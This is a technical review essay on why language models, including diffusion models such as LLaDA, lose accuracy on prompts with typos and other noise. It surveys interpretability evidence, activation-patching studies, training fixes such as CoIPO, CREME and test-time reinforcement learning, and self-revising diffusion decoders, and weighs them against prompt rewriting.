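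The internal states fit this account. In most layers, Qwen3-30B's states for clean and noisy text had a similarity above 0.6, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In a related model, Qwen3-14B, some attention heads (the components that gather information from other tokens) attended mainly to the real letters rather than the inserted characters.

The repair gets worse over longer texts. When Zhuo and colleagues compared the states after each word of one GSM8K problem, the similarity declined as noisy text accumulated. This suggests the model isn't following a fixed rule for skipping every second character, which would work equally well throughout the text. Zhuo and colleagues call the repair *implicit denoising* and say they haven't established how it works.

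The study of typo neurons looked for the individual parts responsible. Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", with and without a typo in the definition. For each neuron $n$, the researchers computed

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\ s_n^{\text{split}}\right),$$

where $s_n$ is its average activation on each version of the text. Subtracting the larger of the other two values excludes neurons that merely react to unusual splits. They called the top 0.5% *typo neurons* and switched them off in Gemma 2:

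| Model | Clean: normal → switched off | Typo: normal → switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 → 84 | 86 → 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 → 93 | 93 → 90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 → 96 | 95 → 91 |

The clean scores start at 100% because the researchers chose definitions that each model could already solve. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect on the typo scores, so the typo neurons matter. But switching off the typo neurons hurt clean prompts at least as much as misspelt ones. These neurons apparently do general work on word forms, which typos make harder, and the method can't distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt.

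The evidence for special attention heads is weaker. The heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention more widely over the context. Switching them off in Gemma 2 27B lowered accuracy with typos from 95% to 67%, but switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 33%.

The bottleneck is still possible, and two studies of other tasks make it somewhat plausible. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) attributes models' errors in counting the letters in a word to a late stage that suppresses information the model has already encoded. *Masks Can Be Distracting* found a weakness specific to diffusion models, in which the masks that hold space for the answer can make it harder for the model to use the text before them, even when that text has no errors. If typos reduce LLaDA's accuracy more as the number of masks grows, part of the damage from noise would depend on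 the conditions of generation.

### Restoring clean states

*Activation patching* can test whether a model's internal states cause its answer, which a probe can't. If copying states from a clean run into a noisy one restores the right answer, those states contained what the noisy run was missing.

Labiosa and colleagues did this with typos, scanning errors and other surface noise. In Llama-3-8B, one of the four models that Yadav and colleagues tested, clean states helped most at layer 1 and still helped up to layer 8. In Qwen2.5-14B, patching a single layer in the first third of the network recovered 73% of the failed examples on average, compared with 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last third. Patching in random values recovered 21%, so almost any disturbance would have produced some of these recoveries.

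Garg and Beck patched corrupted and clean positions separately. In a small model they had trained only on clean number sequences, patching a corrupted position at the first layer had about 20 times as much effect as patching a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the clean positions had the larger effect. Near the output, almost all of the effect came from patching the position where the model predicts the next token. The pretrained models showed the same shift. The effect of a corrupted word starts at that word's position and spreads to others, so patching that position in a later layer is too late to undo it.

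Patching the early layers works well partly because of the method itself. Restoring every position at the first layer is almost the same as supplying the clean prompt, since all later layers then compute from clean states. These experiments therefore don't prove that the early layers are defective, but they do show that the later layers can produce the right answer from clean states, which is hard to reconcile with a fault that lies "entirely" in the decoder. When a prompt contains a typo, either a cleaner input or a more tolerant decoder would prevent the error, so there is no single answer to which one is at fault.

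Labiosa and colleagues also found that in Phi-3.5, restoring clean states worked best in layers 1 to 8, but the amount of divergence didn't distinguish failing prompts from surviving ones until about layer 20 of 32. Someone who looked only at divergence would have wrongly concluded that the problem starts late.

*Fragile Reasoning* reports more mixed results. Han and colleagues took 677 GSM8K problems and either changed the characters' names or rewrote the number formats, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". The new text is still correct, so these changes aren't noise. For each of three models, they selected 60 problems that the model had solved in the original form but not the altered one, and patched the tokens that differed. The last column gives the best result from repairs that don't need the clean run, such as adding an average correction to the model's states or retraining a few layers.

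| Model | Problems that went from right to wrong | Recovered by patching | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

Han and colleagues conclude that failures are localised in Llama-3 but spread across many layers and components in the other two models. If so, no single fault, in decoding or elsewhere, would explain the failures in all three.

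The zero for Qwen may have a simpler cause, misaligned tokens. "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens. When they do, every later position shifts, and a patch can replace the state for one word with the state for another. Garg and Beck avoided this by patching only texts whose tokens line up, but Han and colleagues don't describe any alignment. They also don't report patching all layers at once, which should recover nearly every answer if the procedure works. Labiosa and colleagues ran that check, and on Qwen2.5-7B it recovered only 67% of the failures, so they treat their patching results for that model as exploratory.

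The failure rates also look doubtful. With altered number formats, Mistral went from right to wrong on 63.1% of all the problems, so it must have solved at least that many originally. Labiosa and colleagues measured only 59.6% accuracy on clean GSM8K for a newer version of Mistral. The two studies used different problems and prompts, but the scoring may have counted some correct answers as wrong, such as "5 dollars" when the answer key had "5".

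In Llama-3, patching recovered 72% of the failures because each patch came from a clean run of the same problem. Repairs made without the clean text recovered 12%. A prompt editor must also work without the clean text, because it has only the prompt the user typed.

### Oracle tests that would locate the fault

All these patching experiments used autoregressive models, so they can't establish what goes wrong in LLaDA or Dream. Yadav and colleagues could learn much of this from oracle tests, because they damaged the prompts themselves and have the original text of each one.

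The 60-word example shows what each test isolates. Suppose that IPM masks half of the valid words and that the other numbers stay the same:

| Test | Words to replace | Replacements | Wrong words left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy prompt | None | None | 9.0 |
| Ordinary IPM | IPM's choice | The model's guesses | 11.0 |
| Position oracle | Exactly the corrupted ones | The model's guesses | 2.7 |
| Word oracle | IPM's choice | The true words | 0.9 |
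| Full oracle | Exactly the corrupted ones | The true words | 0 |

The full oracle only checks the procedure, since it should return LLaDA to 62.5%. If the position oracle recovered most of the 13 points, IPM's main problem would be detection. If it left LLaDA near 49.5% and the word oracle did well, the problem would be refilling. If both oracles did well, as in the table, improving either detection or refilling could be enough to make the method work.

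These tests explain why IPM fails, but they don't test the bottleneck, because they remove the noise. A more direct test would leave the typos in and mark them, for example with brackets around "capiral" and a note that the bracketed words contain errors. If accuracy rose, it would mean the model can discount typos when they are marked but fails to do so unaided. A control with brackets around random words would show whether the brackets and the note have an effect of their own.

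Because LLaDA rereads the whole prompt at every step, it can also be used to test when the noise does its damage. An experimenter could give it the noisy prompt for the first 64 of its 128 steps and the clean prompt for the rest, or the reverse. If the clean prompt helped only in the first half, the noise would do its damage while the model sets up the solution. Yadav and colleagues' trajectory analysis can't show this, because it compares two complete runs, each with a single prompt.

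To establish a bottleneck, researchers would need to find prompts on which the model identifies the intended word but still answers incorrectly. They could train a probe to detect the word "capital" in the model's internal states when the prompt contains "capiral", with controls for token identity, and apply it to the questions the model gets wrong. If the probe usually found "capital" there, and strengthening that signal restored the right answer, the fault would lie in how the model uses the word after identifying it. If the probe found "capital" mainly on questions the model gets right, the model would be failing to identify the intended word from the typo.

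## What do changes to training or decoding achieve instead?

Yadav and colleagues recommend making the model itself more robust by changing how it is trained or how it generates text, but they tested only edits to the prompt. Other researchers have trained autoregressive models to cope with noisy prompts and report gains, mostly on the kinds of noise used in training. No one seems to have tested such training on diffusion models yet.

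### Training on pairs of clean and noisy prompts

*Towards Self-Robust LLMs* introduces CoIPO, which trains a model to respond to a noisy prompt as it would to the clean version. The training data come from 25 datasets in FLAN, a large collection of language tasks. A program copies each clean prompt and adds one of four kinds of noise to the copy: misspellings, replaced words ("grammar" becomes "typist"), random strings such as "X9K2mN8pQr", or irrelevant phrases such as "and 1+1=2".

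CoIPO turns around a common training method, direct preference optimisation, which compares a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. CoIPO keeps the answer fixed and compares prompts. Let $P$ be a clean prompt with the right answer $y$, $P'$ its noisy copy, and $Q$ a clean prompt for a different task. The model receives each prompt followed by $y$, and at each token $t$ of the answer it produces a probability distribution $p_t$ over its vocabulary. Training reduces

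$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_t^{P'}\,\|\,p_t^{P}\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_t^{P'}\,\|\,p_t^{Q}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and the model gives "no" a probability of 90% after the clean prompt but 50% after the noisy one, the first term is 0.51. The second term pushes the predictions for the noisy prompt away from those for the unrelated task.

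This loss never directly rewards a right answer, because a model that is equally wrong on $P$ and $P'$ also brings the first term to zero. The paper's settings include a "contrastive loss ratio" of 1,000, so the code probably adds ordinary training on the right answers, but the formula doesn't include it.

The choice of $Q$ is a bigger worry. $Q$ comes from a different task, so the model only has to distinguish, say, a question about paraphrases from one about film reviews. The loss doesn't penalise a model for treating "minimum" as a misspelt "maximum". Preventing that would require $Q$ to sometimes be the same prompt with one decisive word changed.

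The test set, NoisyPromptBench, covers five classification tasks, each with eight clean instructions, and adds the same four kinds of noise. All eight clean instructions for one task mistakenly give the answer options as "entailment" or "not_equivalent", although the second label belongs to a different task. The table shows accuracy for Alpaca and Qwen2.5-7B, with the noisy figures averaged over the four kinds of noise. CoIN is an earlier contrastive method that compares the model's internal states instead of its predictions.

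| Model | Training | Clean | Noisy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | None | 55.1 | 44.5 | 10.6 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts | 57.3 | 54.1 | 3.2 |
| | CoIN | 61.9 | 57.8 | 4.1 |
| | CoIPO | 67.0 | 63.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 75.3 | 71.5 | 3.8 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts | 77.9 | 76.6 | 1.4 |
| | CoIN | 82.9 | 81.1 | 1.8 |
| | CoIPO | 83.9 | 83.3 | 0.5 |

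CoIPO raised Alpaca's accuracy by 18.6 points on noisy prompts and 11.9 points on clean ones. For Qwen, the gains were 11.9 and 8.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from better handling of noise. Training on the same tasks probably explains much of it, since the training data include at least one of the five test tasks. CoIPO still reduced the effect of noise substantially. With misspellings alone, the drop in Alpaca's accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 6.0, and the drop in Qwen's from 3.1 to zero.

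Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts with the right answers reduced the accuracy lost to noise about as well as CoIPO did. CoIPO's main advantage was higher accuracy on both clean and noisy prompts, and this advantage shrank as models got larger. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, CoIPO averaged 84.9% on noisy prompts and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 84.0%.

The paper also compares CoIPO with two methods that edit the prompt. One of them, BATPrompt, identifies how clean and noisy prompts differ and writes an improved instruction. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73.4% on noisy prompts with BATPrompt and 71.5% with neither method. If the questions were the same, BATPrompt recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise. CoIPO scored ten points higher than BATPrompt, largely because its model was trained on the tasks. A fairer comparison would pair a prompt rewriter with a model trained on the same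 tasks.

The other method, PromptAgent, lowered accuracy on a paraphrase task from 58% for the untreated model to 39.6%. PromptAgent searches for instructions that work better and mostly leaves errors in place, so this result is only weak evidence about rewriting. The paper also compares PromptAgent's score on this task with CoIPO's average over all five tasks, 83.5%, although CoIPO scored 77.6% on the paraphrase task. Neither comparison includes a model that simply corrects the prompt, as in self-denoising.

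CoIPO did little harm to performance elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 70.1% to 74.4% on clean GSM8K problems but fell from 35.6% to 32.8% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The paper doesn't report results on kinds of noise absent from training, which people running a service would most need.

### Editing one layer

A much smaller intervention is possible. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, change a single weight matrix in a code model, using one clean prompt and one noisy copy. To choose the layer, their method, CREME, applies activation patching to one layer at a time and selects the layer where the clean states restore the most working programs. It then adjusts the matrix in at most 20 steps to reduce

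$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(h^{\text{noisy}}, h^{\text{clean}}\bigr) + 0.1\,\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(h^{\text{clean}}_{\text{new}}, h^{\text{clean}}\bigr),$$

where $h$ stands for the states at that layer and MSE for their mean squared difference. The first term moves the noisy prompt's states towards the original clean ones. The second keeps the clean prompt's states from moving.

Liu and colleagues then tested each edited model on other prompts with the same kind of noise. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed their tests when the prompts had both missing letters and keyboard typos.

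| Model and tasks | Clean | Noisy | Self-denoising | CREME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, HumanEval | 60.0 | 22.0 | 6.2 | 30.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B, MBPP | 68.8 | 20.8 | 3.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, HumanEval | 73.9 | 30.0 | 1.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, MBPP | 78.0 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 39.6 |

A second test, on prompts with missing prepositions, gave similar results. CREME helped in all four cases, while self-denoising helped in only one, Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP. According to the abstract, CREME improves accuracy by 63%, but that is relative to the score on noisy prompts. Averaged over all eight cases, CREME recovered 31% of the accuracy lost to noise. Representation alignment, which Agrawal and colleagues had tested on instructions, recovered 23%.

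Self-denoising's poor results are a reason to be careful about rewriting prompts that contain code. Liu and colleagues point out that their CodeLlama wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it may have failed to follow a request to correct a text. They also note that HumanEval's prompts are more than twice as long as MBPP's, which gives a rewrite more chances to change the meaning. But a fall from 30.0% to 1.4% looks too steep for either reason to explain. Perhaps the rewrites also lost the function header or the layout that the tests depend on.

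All these figures come from prompts on which noise had lowered the pass rate by at least 30 percentage points, so the average benefit across ordinary noisy prompts would be smaller. On clean prompts, average pass rates changed by 0.7 points or less in a check with 40 edits for each combination of model and task set.

Liu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to noise is located in the middle and later layers. In CodeLlama, they chose layer 28 or 30 of 32 in over 40% of cases. This seems to conflict with the patching results of Labiosa and colleagues, who found that clean states helped most in the early layers of Llama-3-8B. CREME's selection rule may explain part of the difference. When several layers restore equally many programs, CREME chooses the one where clean and noisy states differ most. It runs only a few noisy copies per prompt, so ties must be common. The rule may therefore favour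 later layers, where differences have had more layers to build up.

### Learning from the noisy prompts themselves

CoIPO and CREME both need the clean version of a prompt, but *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't. The model keeps learning from the noisy prompts it receives, without correct answers or program tests to guide it.

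For each prompt, the model first writes a corrected version. If the correction changes the length by more than half, the procedure keeps the original prompt instead. The model then writes 64 programs from the corrected prompt. The procedure groups programs that have the same structure, ignoring variable names, and takes one from the largest group as a provisional target. The model then writes 32 programs from the noisy prompt. Half of each program's reward depends on its similarity to the target, and the rest on containing code and not repeating the prompt. After 100 rounds of training, the model answers noisy prompts directly.

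Yang and colleagues tested three models on three sets of programming tasks, each with noise in characters, words or whole paragraphs. The table shows the average change in percentage points over the nine combinations, calculated from their results.

| Model | Few-shot rewriting | Rewriting by a 480B model | Iterative self-denoising | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | +0.8 | −6.6 | +0.8 | +4.0 |
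| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | −0.4 | −1.9 | +0.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | −10.9 | −4.6 | −1.1 | +3.0 |

Test-time training improved all 27 combinations. The individual gains were small, sometimes only two or three problems, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of the rewriting results probably reflect broken formatting. On MBPP with paragraph noise, corrections by the 480-billion-parameter model lowered the smallest model's score from 46.6% to 0.2%, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still solved 54.0% of the problems with the same corrector. The corrected prompts were therefore still usable, and something about their form must have made the smallest model fail. A more careful rewriter might have done much better than these averages suggest.

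Much of the training's benefit also comes from rewriting the prompts. When Yang and colleagues took the targets from the noisy prompts instead of the corrected ones, the smallest model's average gain fell from 4.0 points to 1.4. The same model gained only 0.8 points from correcting prompts before answering. Corrections seem more useful for training than for answering, perhaps because a bad correction can directly spoil an answer, whereas in training it affects the model only through a vote over 64 programs.

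The gains from training on one kind of noise carry over only weakly to other kinds. After training on paragraph noise in HumanEval, the smallest model solved one more problem with character noise and three more with word noise. It had solved four and eight more when trained directly on those kinds of noise.

The method also trains the model to reproduce errors when most of the 64 programs share a bug or the correction drops a requirement. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also suggest training a copy of the model in the background so that users don't have to wait.

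### Distracting text is a different problem

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares more kinds of remedy than any of these studies, but its noise is correctly spelt text irrelevant to the question: a random document, an unrelated chat, or a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Such passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over 11 test sets from 77.8 to 48.0.

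The remedies were a prompting technique for long documents, supervised training on noisy examples, and reinforcement learning. In one version of reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on the final answer. In the other, the model also received a reward for quoting or restating the helpful part of the text while it reasoned. These are the averages for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Remedy | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading passage |
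|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 49.4 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 45.6 | 48.6 | 42.2 |
| Supervised training | 32.1 | 34.6 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement, answer only | 46.2 | 50.3 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement, answer and source | 47.6 | 50.5 | 44.4 |

The smaller models gained more from reinforcement learning, but the largest gain reported for one of them, Qwen3-4B, is a mistake. The paper reports that its average with random documents rose from 35.7 to 55.5, a 55% improvement. The averages are harmonic means, and the 11 scores in that table row have a harmonic mean of 44.6, so the improvement is 25%.

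Supervised training lowered performance in eight of nine comparisons, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model losing what it had learned before. Ordinary fine-tuning helped in the CoIPO experiments. The results probably differ because CoIPO's test tasks resemble its training tasks, while Lee and colleagues tested mathematics, tool use and other skills that their training could easily disturb. A model fine-tuned to handle typos better in one task therefore needs to be tested on everything else it is used for.

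Lee and colleagues also tried three methods that reorganise the context before the model answers. These brought little improvement and sometimes discarded information the model needed, which is also a risk with prompt patching. For typos, the closest equivalent of their second reward would be a reward for restating the question correctly, which the training in *GSM-Noise* did not include.

### Diffusion decoders that revise their answers

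All of these training experiments used autoregressive models. Work on diffusion models has focused on letting them revise their own answers. Plain masked diffusion models can't do this because they are never trained to revise a visible token, as Kuleshov and colleagues explain.

*Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) points out that samplers that remask revealed tokens at random don't identify the wrong ones, and that they need many extra steps. Its method therefore trains the model to find likely errors and mask them. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) needs no training and uses the model's own probabilities to choose which tokens to mask. The token-scoring add-on by Kim and colleagues does need training. *NAVIRA* (2026) explains that the add-on learns from half-finished texts, with each predicted token labeled by whether it matches the original.

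Other methods let the model overwrite visible tokens directly. In *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), the model trains on texts that contain its own wrong predictions and learns to restore the originals. It fills any masks first, then corrects what it has written. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) recomputes every position at each step, so a token can stay, become a mask again or be replaced by another token. This works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to correctness, so the method also trains the model on the errors it makes while generating. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) builds correction into training by changing how it corrupts the text.

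All of these methods are designed to revise the text that the model generates, not the user's prompt. As of early October 2026, none seems to have a published test on prompts with typos. The recommendation by Yadav and colleagues therefore remains untested for diffusion models.

A decoder that revises only its answer might well repair the errors that Romanou and colleagues saw models copy into their programs, such as "numbe r". It is less likely to help when the model has misread the question. If "capiral" leads the model to give the population of France instead of its capital, the answer is fluent and consistent, so nothing in it looks like an error.

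Extending revision to the prompt would be technically simple, since a model that corrects visible text could treat the question as a draft. But the model would have learned to fix a model's own errors, which are mostly real words in the wrong place, rather than typos, which leave fragments such as "iral". Revising the prompt would also bring back the main danger of input prompt masking, the loss of unusual but correct words. Adding typos to the questions in LLaDA's fine-tuning data while leaving the answers clean would avoid that danger and test the recommendation more directly.

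Newer designs would at least make it easier to find where in the model noise causes errors. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, Google's and NVIDIA's recent diffusion models have an encoder that processes the existing text and a smaller decoder that refines the new block. LLaDA is not divided this way. With an encoder-decoder model, researchers could give the decoder the encoder's output for the clean prompt and check whether this restores the answer.

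### What it costs to change the model

Training a model requires access to its weights, so a company can retrain its own model, but a customer who uses it through an interface can only edit the prompt. CoIPO trains a small set of extra weights and CREME changes one matrix, so neither takes much compute by the standards of language models. Test-time training takes more because it uses 96 programs per prompt in every round.

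In return, CoIPO and CREME add no time when a user asks a question, while BATPrompt added 16 seconds per prompt. Rewriting a short question once should take much less time, but it still delays every request, including those with no errors.

Matching the training to the noise is harder. CREME makes a separate edit for each kind of noise, and it recovers only 16% of the loss from rephrased sentences, less than for most spelling errors. A service receives many kinds of noise at once, so its operators can't pick the right edit in advance. A rewriter is more flexible because a new instruction or example is enough to adapt it, as in the experiments with inserted characters.

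Training can also lower accuracy on clean prompts. CoIN helped Qwen2.5-7B but reduced Qwen2.5-14B's clean accuracy from 80.0% to 74.9% in the CoIPO experiments. A bad training run affects every user until someone restores the old weights, whereas a bad prompt rewrite affects only one request.

Rewriting the prompt also makes mistakes easier for the user to correct. A service that does this can show "Did you mean Australia?" beside the original "Austrlia" and let the user reject the change. If a model trained to handle typos interprets the word as Australia without showing that it has done so, the user sees only the answer, "Canberra", and has to work out what went wrong if they meant something else.
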